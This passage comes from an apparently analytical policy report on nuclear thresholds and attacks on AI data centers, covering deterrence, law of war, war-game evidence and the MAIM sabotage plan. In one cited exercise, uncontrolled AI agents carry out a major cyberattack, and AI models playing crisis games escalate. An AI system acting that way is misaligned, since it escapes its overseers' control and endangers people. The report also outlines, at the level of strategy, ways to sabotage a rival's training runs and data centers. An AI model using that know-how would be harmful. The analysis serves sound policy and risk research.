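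With ten more campuses at stake, the defender's expected harm is about 20 times as high after a nuclear reply as after a conventional one. The nuclear reply reduces expected harm from further attacks by 4 units but adds 290 units of expected nuclear damage. With 100 campuses at stake, the nuclear reply would still be worse, at 310 units of expected harm compared with 60 for the conventional reply.

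If the defender believes that falling behind in AI would let its rival destroy or dominate it, however, the nuclear reply brings the smaller loss, at 400 units against 510. This holds only if the defender values the AI race at more than 725 units, which makes losing it nearly three-quarters as bad as a nuclear attack on its cities.

Even that belief is not enough if a conventional strike would remove the danger as well as a nuclear one, because the defender would then gain nothing from using nuclear weapons, however high the stakes. A rival's lead in AI rests on data centers, power lines and substations, which missiles and drones can destroy. On these numbers, a nuclear reply makes sense only when the stakes are nearly as high as the defender's survival and the rival's project is beyond the reach of conventional weapons, perhaps because it is deep underground or the defender has used up its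 missiles.

The comparison counts only damage to the defender. If the attacker had no nuclear weapons, there would be no risk of nuclear retaliation, and the same calculation would favor a nuclear response to an attack on ten campuses. The calculation leaves out the foreign civilians killed, the end of more than 80 years without nuclear use, and the reaction of allies. Sagan argues that American nuclear use would also push many states that could build nuclear weapons to reconsider their decision not to.

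A leader who sincerely believed that the country's survival depended on keeping a data center campus could therefore make a credible threat. It would be difficult to convince the attacker that the belief was sincere, since a leader who did not hold it would have good reason to say the same thing.

### Why officials want to keep the option

American officials defended a possible nuclear response to cyberattack long before the 2018 review. In May 2009 General Kevin Chilton, then head of Strategic Command, told reporters that he saw no reason to treat cyberattack differently from other attacks on the United States. "Why would we tie the president's hands?" he asked, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *I'll See Your Cyber Attack and Raise You Nuclear Armageddon* (2009). Around the same time, James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary and vice-chairman of a congressional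 commission on nuclear strategy, told senators that there was "no defense against a sophisticated cyber warfare attack" and that the United States might need a nuclear response to such an attack.

Schlesinger reasons that a state that cannot block an attack has to rely on the fear of punishment. This argument is stronger for a power grid than for a data center, because AI developers keep earlier copies of their models and customers can copy their data elsewhere. Yandex had restored most of the affected customer data within about a month of the Ukrainian strikes.

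In 2018 officials also argued that listing examples would keep adversaries from crossing the threshold by accident, and they again declined to rule out a nuclear response to a grave enough cyberattack.

Two papers from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, make the current case for keeping the option of nuclear first use. Massa and Marine (2025), in *A five-pillar plan to deter strategic attacks*, want the United States to reserve that option for "extreme cases" and stay vague about which attacks qualify, so that no adversary can assume a non-nuclear strategic attack won't draw a nuclear response. Their examples are the release of a deadly pathogen, a cyberattack that disrupts critical infrastructure and large parts of the economy, and large conventional strikes on American forces. Kroenig and Rosenstein, in *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration*, argue that an open first-use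 option forces an adversary to assume that nuclear escalation is possible, reassures allies, and backs up conventional deterrence.

These arguments can hold even if a nuclear reply would be unwise. If a less than 1 percent chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to deter an attack, a government can get some protection from a threat it would almost certainly never carry out. Massa and Marine also want the government to identify attackers quickly and make infrastructure more resilient.

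### Did the threat work in 1991?

Supporters of nuclear threats have often cited the Gulf War, when Iraq had chemical and biological weapons but did not use them against the American-led coalition. On January 9, 1991, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that the American people would demand "the strongest possible response" to certain actions. Secretary of State James Baker later wrote that he had deliberately left Iraq's foreign minister with the impression that a chemical or biological attack could bring tactical nuclear retaliation. Wafic al-Samarrai, the head of Iraqi military intelligence, said afterward that Saddam had been sure the Americans would use nuclear weapons.

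Sagan doubts this account. Iraqi officials gained sympathy by presenting their country as the victim of nuclear threats, and they could more easily tell their commanders that Saddam had spared the people a nuclear attack than that he had feared losing power. Baker had also threatened to remove the Iraqi regime, which may have frightened Saddam more. Sagan concludes that nobody knows what effect the nuclear hints had.

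Bush's letter also warned Iraq against terrorism and the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and Iraq did both. The oil fields are the nearest precedent for a threat over data centers, because they were valuable industrial property belonging to an American partner. A vague threat of the gravest consequences did not protect them, and the United States did not answer their destruction with nuclear weapons. This single case is weak evidence, especially since Iraq was already losing the war when its forces set most of the fires.

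At Camp David the previous December, Bush had ruled out nuclear retaliation, even for a chemical or biological attack, and he and his advisers said so in their memoirs. Sagan points out that this disclosure makes the next vague threat look like another bluff, so a future president who wants the same deterrent effect will be tempted to threaten more explicitly.

### Perkovich's objections

Perkovich (2018), in *Really?*, responded in Politico to a *New York Times* report that the draft posture review might threaten nuclear retaliation for cyberattack. Russian hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for up to six hours in December 2015. Perkovich asks readers to imagine that all of Ukraine had lost electricity for weeks and that it had nuclear weapons. He argues that no sane person in Washington would have advised Kyiv to use them and invite a Russian nuclear attack. In his view, the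 United States would likewise lose far more than it gained by turning a cyberwar with Russia or China into a nuclear one.

Perkovich's argument that carrying out the threat would be foolish also weakens it as a deterrent, because an attacker can make the same calculation and will discount the threat accordingly. A defender of the 2018 text therefore can't answer him just by saying that the threat is meant to ensure nobody has to carry it out.

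He also argues that the United States has more to lose than its rivals from a lower nuclear threshold, because its combined conventional and cyber forces are stronger than theirs. If Washington justifies first use after a cyberattack, others can use the same reasoning. The supporters' best answer is that American superiority is no longer assured. Massa and Marine worry about fighting China and Russia at once, and say limited nuclear options could offset conventional weakness in such a war. This answer is somewhat persuasive for a war over Taiwan but much less so for a strike on one campus, to which even an overstretched American military could respond without nuclear weapons.

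### The commitment trap

Sagan accepts that nuclear threats can be believable, which many of their critics deny, but he objects to what makes them believable. A president's threat doesn't change the stakes or the enemy's arsenal, but it means that backing down would do more damage to the president's reputation. An adversary takes the threat more seriously because it knows this. If the adversary attacks anyway, the same pressure pushes the president toward nuclear use that he or she would otherwise have avoided. Sagan calls this a commitment trap, and argues that a government cannot have the extra deterrence without the extra risk.

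His main historical example is John F. Kennedy, who warned in September 1962 against placing offensive missiles in Cuba. When Kennedy learned the next month that Soviet missiles were already there, he felt bound by his warning and told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." The warnings had been ambiguous and came after Moscow had decided to send the missiles, so they increased the pressure on him without stopping the deployment.

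Officials also find it hard to stay ambiguous. In March 1998 General Eugene Habiger, head of Strategic Command, told reporters that under American policy nuclear weapons "will be used" in response to weapons of mass destruction from rogue states. The policy contained no such commitment, but the press reported his version. A government that hinted at nuclear protection for AI campuses would risk a similar misstatement each time an official answered a question about them.

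Sagan describes several ways a believable threat can still fail, and sabotage of AI projects fits most of them. The attacker may keep the damage just below the level it expects would trigger a nuclear response. It may expect to remain unidentified, which is plausible if it corrupts a training run and the developer blames its own engineers. A third country might even attack an American data center campus and make China appear responsible. In each case the threat would not have prevented the attack, and the president would still face pressure to carry it out, possibly against the wrong country.

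Susan Martin, who debated Sagan in *Correspondence* (2001), objected that a state loses its reputation by failing to punish an attack, not by punishing it through different means. On her view, a president who had hinted at using nuclear weapons could respond with a heavy conventional attack without damaging the country's reputation.

Political scientists later tested the trap on 1,001 American adults. Respondents read that North Korea was preparing a chemical attack and saw one of three messages from a fictional president: no threat, an ambiguous threat of an "overwhelming and devastating" response, or an explicit nuclear threat. In the scenario, North Korea then attacked Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and the president ordered either a nuclear or a non-nuclear strike. When the strike was non-nuclear, having made an explicit threat lowered the president's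 approval, but having made an ambiguous one made little difference. After an ambiguous threat, respondents disapproved more of a nuclear strike than of a non-nuclear one, and neither kind of threat increased support for using nuclear weapons.

The results support Martin on ambiguous threats and Sagan on explicit ones, at least among the American public. Allies and enemies may judge differently, and a president may feel trapped even if voters would forgive backing down. The finding is also a problem for supporters of ambiguity, because an adversary has less reason to take a hint of nuclear use seriously if the president can back down without penalty.

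### Proportion and the law of war

Perkovich's remaining objection is legal, a subject that *The Rule of Law and the Role of Strategy in U.S. Nuclear Doctrine* (Sagan and Weiner 2021) covers in much more detail. Since 2013 the Pentagon has said its nuclear plans must follow the law of armed conflict. Strategic Command's lawyers review the plans, and its commanders have said they would refuse an illegal order even from the president. An adversary that believes them has a further reason to doubt a threat that would be illegal to carry out.

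The law imposes three requirements on a nuclear reply:

- **Distinction:** the target must be military, and civilians and civilian property cannot be the object of attack.
- **Proportionality:** the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage.
- **Precaution:** the attacker must take all feasible steps to minimize that harm.

The legal test of proportionality is not a simple comparison between the number of people a nuclear strike would kill and the number killed in the attack that provoked it.

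Many nuclear responses to the loss of a data center would violate the principle of distinction, which bars attacks on civilian objects. The obvious response in kind would be to strike the attacker's data centers, but a purely commercial data center is a civilian object. According to the Nautilus Institute's *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict*, a 2015 paper by Strategic Command lawyers similarly treated infrastructure that helps an enemy only through tax revenue as normally civilian, though it left room to attack such infrastructure after rigorous analysis.

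A data center that runs military systems could be a lawful target, but a nuclear strike on it would be hard to square with the legal principle of precaution. Sagan and Weiner argue that the United States must use conventional weapons if they have a reasonable chance of achieving the military aim. Conventional weapons would have that chance against almost any data center now operating.

A nuclear strike on the attacker's nuclear forces may be disproportionate. Sagan and Weiner say a government judging this may count the lives of its own civilians that the strike would save by preventing further attacks. They think this could justify strikes on North Korea's missiles after North Korea had destroyed an American city, but not a large strike on Russia, because enough Russian weapons would survive to make the killing pointless. The case for a nuclear strike is weaker still after a non-nuclear attack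 on a data center, since the attacker has not used nuclear weapons and might never do so unless provoked.

A government could instead claim a right of reprisal, which lets a state answer an illegal attack with an otherwise illegal act meant to stop further violations. Sagan and Weiner argue that customary law now forbids reprisals against civilians and binds the United States. In New Paradigms Forum's *Are Belligerent Reprisals against Civilians Legal?*, Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, replies that the official American statements they cite did not express legal views. Even if Ford is right, the older rule requires a reprisal to be proportionate to the original violation, and a nuclear attack on civilians would be vastly disproportionate to the burning of a server hall.

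The law does not rule out every nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack. Sagan and Weiner say that a nuclear strike could be "lawful but awful", and concede that governments may break the law in war. But the published American commitment to follow the law makes a nuclear threat over data centers less credible than one over an attack that killed hundreds of thousands of people.

### Experiments on public support

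Survey experiments give some idea of how the public would react to an attack on a data center. For a 2019 article in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described attacks on the United States to American respondents and varied whether the attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought the damage was comparable. The public apparently cares about the means of an attack as well as its effects, although the Pentagon defines a strategic attack by its effects.

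This reluctance helps limit escalation but weakens deterrence. If people see cyberattacks as a lesser kind of violence, a crisis is easier to contain, but a threat to answer a cyberattack with missiles is harder to believe. Slides on cyber strategy from the Hoover Institution (2020) describe thresholds as vital both for keeping American cyberattacks from escalating and for deterring strategic cyberattacks by others.

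Kreps and Das found in *Warring from the virtual to the real* that respondents were much more likely to support air strikes after a cyberattack that killed Americans than after one that did economic damage. Agreement between the two American parties about who was responsible also raised support for retaliation, by a smaller amount but across more kinds of response. A daytime missile strike on a data center campus with construction crews on site would kill people and produce that agreement, while a corrupted training run would kill nobody and might never produce it.

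The political science blog The Monkey Cage (2018) reported a similar reluctance among 800 people recruited through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Faced with a cyber crisis, about 52 percent chose to de-escalate and 30 percent preferred a minor diplomatic or economic escalation. Only 18 percent wanted an escalatory offensive response.

Public support for nuclear use can nevertheless be high after a non-nuclear attack. In a 2015 survey, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described a war that began when Iran sank an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 personnel. Respondents could continue a ground invasion expected to kill 20,000 Americans or drop a nuclear weapon on the city of Mashhad, killing 100,000 civilians. More than half preferred the nuclear strike, so the public would not necessarily restrain a president. But that strike would have saved thousands of American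 soldiers without fear of nuclear retaliation. A nuclear reply to China over a data center would offer neither advantage.

Respondents' support for a nuclear strike also depends on how effective it would be. In 2013 Daryl Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when a conventional one was just as likely to succeed, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. Since conventional weapons work well against data centers and substations, support for a nuclear response against such targets would probably be near the lower figure. Newer work has also found that Americans prefer cyberattacks, followed by conventional strikes, even when expected casualties and effectiveness are the same.

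No published experiment seems to have included an attack on a data center or an AI project. The existing scenarios involve people killed or services lost, and none tests the effect of believing that losing an AI race would threaten the country's survival. Surveys of the public are also only indirect evidence of how presidents and their advisers would respond.

### What a government could say

A government could say nothing specific about AI infrastructure, as the nuclear-armed states do now. Data centers would then fall under existing general language, such as "extreme circumstances" or "critical threat", which doesn't commit the government to a particular response. But potential attackers will draw their own conclusions from 2026, when strikes on data centers brought only conventional replies. An attacker might then treat an American data center campus as an ordinary target and be surprised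 by the reaction.

Naming data centers as a possible nuclear trigger would remove that misunderstanding but create serious problems. The threat would be hard to believe over one campus, and an explicit threat tends to create a commitment trap. Attackers would look for ways to do damage just below the stated threshold. Other governments could copy the wording, and Moscow could claim the same protection for Sberbank's servers. A narrower threat might cover only sites that support nuclear command, where the stakes would justify a graver threat. But identifying those sites would tell an enemy where they are, and the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review covered the command system without naming any sites.

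A government could instead rule out a nuclear response to attacks on AI infrastructure, as China's no-first-use pledge already does. If the United States did the same, it would lose little deterrence against an attack on a single data center campus, but the exclusion would be hard to draft. It would need exceptions for attacks on sites that serve nuclear command and for campaigns that also bring down the power grid, and each exception would restore some of the ambiguity.

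Broader limits on nuclear use might avoid this problem. *The Nuclear Necessity Principle* (Lewis and Sagan 2016) proposes that the United States promise not to use nuclear weapons against any target that conventional weapons could reliably destroy. *Proportionate Deterrence* (Perkovich and Vaddi) would allow nuclear use only when nothing else could stop an existential attack on the United States or its allies and partners. Either policy would rule out a nuclear response in nearly all realistic cases without mentioning AI.

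The fourth possibility is to promise conventional and cyber retaliation. Sagan recommended this for chemical and biological attacks, and suggested that American leaders call their conventional reply "certain, swift, and devastating". He admitted that this would weaken deterrence somewhat. The loss is smaller for data centers, because nobody was likely to believe the nuclear threat much anyway. Russia and Ukraine have also shown that governments will respond to attacks on data centers by bombing data centers.

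The cyber half of the promise is weaker. According to an article on the website War on the Rocks, a state cannot easily demonstrate a cyber weapon, because the other side may then fix the flaw it exploits. Cyberattacks also tend to do less damage, so the threat of one is less frightening.

Conventional threats can also lack credibility. China would have good reason to doubt that the United States would bomb its territory over a corrupted training run, since that would start a war between nuclear powers. A president who had promised to do so would also face a commitment trap. The promise of conventional retaliation should therefore be firm for physical attacks on data centers and looser for sabotage by code, where the government may not know who was responsible.

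Washington's October 2025 order on Qatar is already a step in this direction, and it makes no nuclear threat. A similar statement about AI campuses in the United States, with no new nuclear language, would be credible to an attacker. The existing nuclear declaration on extreme circumstances would still cover an attack that did far more than destroy computers.

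## How else could a strike on AI infrastructure lead to nuclear use?

A leader who deliberately used a nuclear weapon in response to the loss of a data center would have to think the loss was worth the risk of nuclear war. A strike could also lead to nuclear use without anyone making that judgment. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution distinguishes deliberate use from inadvertent escalation, in which a state fighting a conventional war turns to nuclear weapons because of consequences nobody intended, and from accidents, such as a launch after a misunderstood order. The Atlantic Council (2021) counts Barry Posen's 1991 book among the most important works on inadvertent escalation.

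A strike on AI infrastructure could disable a network that nuclear forces also use, or start an exchange of conventional attacks that eventually reaches nuclear forces. It could make the victim so afraid of its rival's future AI that it acts early. Either side could also be wrong about who attacked or what the attack hit.

### A network that nuclear forces share

Entanglement is the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear functions in one system. A volume that Carnegie produced with Russian and Chinese teams also uses the word for missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and for conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces.

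Suppose China destroys an American cloud region to halt a training run, and the same buildings relay data from missile-warning satellites. The path to nuclear use would then have four steps:

1. The warning system loses data that its backups don't fully replace.
2. Officers have to explain the loss to the president, and one explanation is that China is blinding the United States before launching missiles.
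3. The president believes this, although no other sensor has detected a launch.
4. The president decides that waiting is more dangerous than using nuclear weapons.

James Acton called this kind of error "misinterpreted warning" in his 2018 article *Escalation through Entanglement*. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), he gives the example of a war in which Washington wrongly concludes that Russia is hacking the US early-warning system. American missile defenses use that system's data, so US officials might infer that Moscow was weakening the defenses before a nuclear attack.

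The sequence could stop at any step. Good backups would prevent it from starting. If the remaining sensors showed no missiles, a nuclear attack would soon look less likely. China could also announce what it had struck and why, though the president might not believe it. American submarines at sea would survive a first strike, so the president could wait. Chinese and Russian leaders are more afraid of losing their arsenals, so they would be under more pressure at the last step. Acton thinks they would be more likely to use a few weapons to frighten the opponent into backing down than to try to disarm it.

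Malicious code could cause the same confusion. Malware meant only to ruin an AI model might spread from a cloud provider's network into one that supports nuclear operations. Military planners can see what surrounds a building they intend to bomb, but Acton explains that cyberattackers rarely know all the connections between networks and usually can't test their code in advance. Isolating a sensitive network reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

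A strike could set off a false alarm even if it affected no nuclear system. Sophisticated cyberattacks are hard to detect, so a state that believes its opponent's hackers are highly skilled may conclude that it is under attack without any sign of one. Operators also have a motive to blame hackers when their own equipment fails. An ordinary fault in a command network would look suspicious in the hours after a foreign power burned a data center campus.

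The main weakness of this scenario is the lack of public evidence that any commercial cloud region carries nuclear warning data or launch orders. Acton shows that the United States uses some of the same warning and communications systems for nuclear and conventional operations, and thinks China and Russia may do so too, but his examples are military systems. A strike can still affect customers the attacker wasn't aiming at, as Ukraine's strike on Yandex did. The overlap between commercial and military systems may also grow. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that data centers that train and run military AI could plausibly become targets, like the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists.

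Schneider also argues that inadvertent nuclear use is most likely when nuclear and conventional functions share a few large hubs. A network with many small nodes and several paths between them withstands the loss of a node better, but attackers and users are less sure what an attack has affected. She draws these hypotheses from network theory and has not tested them on real command systems.

### Do leaders strike first when they doubt their own command?

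The last step above is a decision about nuclear use, and a war game provides some evidence on how people make it. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes the game, which was run 12 times with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, MIT, Thailand and Norway. About 71 percent of the players were American. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 16 percent claimed nuclear expertise.

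Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state with a rival of equal strength. In the first crisis, the rival stirred up a revolt in a disputed region and took it over. In the second, it invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. The researchers randomly gave some teams an "exploit", a way to hack the rival's nuclear command, and told others that they had a "vulnerability" the rival could hack. Other teams had both or neither. The briefings said that a hack would probably stop the victim from launching for an unknown length of time.

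| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and 9 percent of teams did in the second. Many players whose teams had only a vulnerability said it made them more cautious about using nuclear weapons (60 percent in the first crisis and 48 percent in the second). Some doubted that their weapons would work.

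Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence was more dangerous than fear. In the second crisis, more than 80 percent of teams with an exploit used it, and just over 30 percent of teams without one still included one in their plans. Of the 43 teams that planned to attack the rival's nuclear forces, all but four also planned to hack its command system.

Vulnerability did create a different danger, because some teams responded by giving launch authority to lower-level commanders or automated systems. One team told those commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the rival had attacked only the command network. Under such orders, a strike on a shared data center could start a nuclear war without any decision by the head of state.

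The game is limited evidence of how real leaders would act. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fairly trustworthy, but only about ten teams used nuclear weapons, too few to conclude much from the difference between 21 and 11 percent. The researchers deliberately made the hack more powerful than a real one is likely to be. Teams had no live opponent, so the game can't show how one side's move provokes the next. Players with a vulnerability were worrying about a hack that had not happened, whereas a president whose warning data had just disappeared would be facing an actual loss.

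Players also face no real consequences for bad choices. Real leaders would probably be more careful with nuclear weapons, though they might also be more frightened. The game is decent evidence that fear of a cyberattack does not by itself make people strike first, but it is little help in estimating how often leaders would use nuclear weapons in such a crisis.

### From a reprisal to a wider war

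Conventional escalation could lead to nuclear use even if the data center had no connection to nuclear forces. Suppose China bombed an American data center and the United States responded by hitting a Chinese one and the base that launched the attack. China might then strike American bases in Japan or Guam. By then the war would have little to do with AI, and each side would want to destroy the missiles and command posts being used against it.

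China's DF-26 missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, so American commanders who attack them to protect their ships could destroy part of China's nuclear force without meaning to. Beijing might then threaten to use nuclear weapons, or use them, to stop the attacks. Its no-first-use pledge forbids using them first, but outsiders doubt the pledge most when China's nuclear forces are under attack. Schneider cites the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, who identifies dual-capable weapons and command systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces as sources of inadvertent escalation between the two countries.

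Either government could stop after any exchange, retaliate only in kind, or avoid missiles that might be nuclear. Russia and Ukraine kept to conventional weapons when they bombed each other's data centers, and India and Pakistan stopped after four days in May 2025. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), think attacks on data centers are probably unnecessary but accept that states in dire circumstances might move on to "broader hostilities".

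War games about Taiwan cover the later stages of such a war. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) describes a US-China game set in 2028. The designers ran it 15 times, varying China's nuclear posture and whether American forces were allowed to strike the Chinese mainland. In these games, China faced the most pressure to use nuclear weapons when its invasion was close to failing.

The Heritage Foundation (2026) held an exercise in October 2025 about a war over Taiwan in 2030, and concluded that intense fighting would create "compelling pressures" for nuclear use in the region. But Heritage designed the scenario to introduce nuclear escalation three weeks into the war, so the exercise doesn't show how likely escalation would be.

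Both exercises involved a war over Taiwan, for which China's leaders might take great risks. In a war that began over a data center, the stakes would have to grow to a similar level before either side faced the same pressure.

### Fear of what the rival's AI will do next

A state that lost its best AI campus might conclude that the attacker was about to gain a decisive lead. It might also believe that advanced AI would soon let the attacker find the state's submarines and mobile missiles, or disable its command system. If the state believed both, it could threaten to use nuclear weapons, or use them, while its arsenal still worked. It would be acting deliberately, to prevent a future threat rather than to punish the strike.

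Some writers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks, take this fear seriously. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI could make nuclear weapons much easier to locate, which would push every nuclear power toward hair-trigger alert. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that Washington prepare detailed plans in case a nuclear-armed adversary, believing an American project is near a decisive advantage, threatens force "up to and including nuclear strikes".

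This fear would lead to nuclear use only if the government believed that its rival's AI was nearly ready, that this AI would soon make a disarming attack possible, and that nuclear weapons could prevent this but conventional ones could not. All three beliefs are open to doubt. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into military or economic power, and might sometimes fail. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AGI could make nuclear weapons easier to protect in some respects. The rival's nuclear forces would also still be intact, so using nuclear weapons could bring about the disaster the government feared.

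Governments have faced a similar choice before. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear installations before its first nuclear test in 1964, and Soviet officials hinted at such an attack in 1969, but neither country went ahead. These cases are somewhat reassuring about preventive attacks, but the United States and the Soviet Union had far larger arsenals than China and did not expect to lose them.

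Recent exercises suggest that leaders' beliefs about AI could strongly affect their decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise that the research organization RAND ran six times. Players advising the president learned that China had begun a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. These beliefs also affected how seriously players considered options that might destabilize relations with China.

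By contrast, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found that varying a rival's AI capabilities had no observable effect on players' strategy in its 2023 games, whose players had at least ten years of national security experience. The results are compatible, because a rival that uses more AI in its national security agencies is much less alarming than one about to build AGI.

### Blaming the wrong state or misreading the target

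In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, officials discovered that hackers had broken into American military networks. Richard Clarke, then a White House official, recalled that officials "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Acton uses the episode to show that leaders in a crisis may have to act before investigators can identify an intruder, and are likely to suspect the enemy they already face. If a third country corrupted an American AI training run during a standoff over Taiwan, China would be the obvious suspect.

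Leaders can also mistake an attacker's purpose. Acton notes that investigators may need a long time to tell spying software from destructive code, and even spying on nuclear networks can look like preparation for an attack. Physical damage can be ambiguous too, as it was at first when Ukrainian drones hit Sasovo.

Leaders seem to be more cautious when they are unsure who attacked them. Players in a series of cyber war games responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was responsible, according to a report republished by the Republic of Agora (2025). *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, that began with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. About a week later in the scenario, they learned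 that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack, so any government that had punished China by then would have attacked the wrong party.

A government that has misidentified its attacker is more dangerous if it feels certain than if it knows it is unsure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that large amounts of AI-generated data, time pressure and deception by third parties could make miscalculation more likely. Misidentifying the attacker would not be enough to cause nuclear use, but it could start a conventional war with the wrong country or make the failure of a shared network look like part of a larger attack. Leaders could still prevent escalation by waiting for better evidence, contacting the suspected state, or choosing a response they could reverse.

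### Which routes are the more plausible?

Nobody seems to have published a war game or tabletop exercise built around a strike on data centers. RAND has run hundreds of AGI simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*, but neither of the two described above involves such a strike. In August 2026 CNAS recommended an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

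Other researchers have used AI models as players in crisis games. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states and argues that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. Such games provide evidence about the models but not about human leaders.

Conventional escalation is the most plausible of the four routes. Governments often answer bombing with bombing, and every stage except nuclear use has occurred in recent wars. The main reason for doubt is that a data center matters far less than avoiding a war between nuclear powers, and leaders would have several chances to stop.

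Damage to a shared data center is less likely to lead to nuclear use, mainly because there is no public sign that nuclear forces rely on one. If the four steps were independent and each had a one-in-three chance, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 1 in 80. But they are not independent, because a president who already expected war would be more likely to believe the worst explanation and less willing to wait. Once a conventional war had begun, both sides would also have military reasons to attack shared satellites and command systems, so entanglement is most dangerous as part of conventional escalation. Mistakes about who attacked are quite likely, especially after cyberattacks, but they would contribute to nuclear use mainly by starting or worsening a conventional war.

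Fear of a rival's future AI is the route to nuclear use with the least evidence behind it, since no government has used force against another's AI project for that reason. The strikes of 2026 did not test this route, because neither Russia nor Ukraine was close to an AI lead. It would become more plausible if the AI race were close and one side had good reason to think that AI was weakening its nuclear deterrent. Even then, a frightened government would be more likely to disperse its missiles, raise their alert level or threaten to use them than to launch them, although a higher alert level would increase the risk of an accident.

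## What do nuclear thresholds mean for plans to sabotage rival AI projects?

No government has attacked a rival's AI project to stop it from pulling ahead, but American writers have published plans for doing so. The best known is MAIM, a plan for mutual sabotage set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. Any such plan assumes that one nuclear-armed state can damage another's data centers without starting a nuclear war. How safe that assumption is depends on the kind of sabotage.

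### What the plans propose

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. They think a state that built it alone could dominate the others, and that a state that built it carelessly could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore answer "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with sabotage, and a government that expected this would have less reason to make the bid. In their view, the AI superpowers are already in this situation because data centers are easy to attack, and governments should preserve this situation.

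"Superintelligence Strategy" describes sabotage as an escalation ladder. A state begins with espionage to learn what its rival is building. It can then use insiders or hackers to covertly spoil a training run. If that fails, it can openly launch cyberattacks on data centers' power and cooling, then use missiles or bombs, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama White House official, considers the problem from the American side in a report on AGI that CNAS published in August 2026. He writes on the assumption that AGI is imminent or already exists, and divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that the phases may blur if nobody can observe the moment AGI arrives, which would make it hard to time a strike just before then.

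TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports how Stokes ranks the options. He says cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", while missile and bomb attacks would be the last and most dangerous option. He also wants the United States to be ready to steal China's technology. At an online event in early September, he said American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. Stokes was asking for contingency plans, including plans to strike Chinese data centers before China achieved AGI, but TechRadar's headline presents this as a call to bomb China.

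Under MAIM, at least in theory, each side gives up the race in return for the other doing the same. Stokes's plan would stop China but let the United States continue, so Beijing would gain nothing by accepting it.

### Beijing's reaction

The Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, responded in September with an editorial calling talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It pointed to the think tank's ties to the US government, including through its co-founder Kurt Campbell, who later became a White House coordinator for Asia. The editorial also briefly noted that "China and the US are nuclear powers" and said the meaning of military strikes on Chinese data centers "needs no elaboration".

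The passage is a reminder of China's arsenal, but it does not threaten nuclear use. The newspaper does not speak for the government, whose no-first-use pledge would rule out a nuclear reply. An American official reading the passage might still wonder whether the pledge would survive a bombing campaign, and the newspaper probably wouldn't object to that doubt.

The editorial also warned of the consequences if any country could label another's supercomputers, chip plants, power grids or communications hubs a "strategic threat". China has reason to worry, because Stokes would apply that label to Chinese data centers. But the same objection applies to MAIM, under which China would threaten American data centers.

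### Climbing the ladder

**Espionage** falls far short of any declared condition for nuclear use, and the government responsible can usually deny it. The main danger is that the victim mistakes spying software for preparations to attack, especially on a network that nuclear forces also use.

Spying doesn't delay a rival, but it can narrow the gap in capability between the two states. For that reason, Hendrycks suggested in a comment under a critical article that stealing a rival's model is arguably a maiming attack too. He didn't mention that theft also leaves the victim with its model, data centers and plans, so its leaders have much less reason to think that their country's survival is at stake. However, a thief with fewer chips can't run as many copies of the model or improve it as fast.

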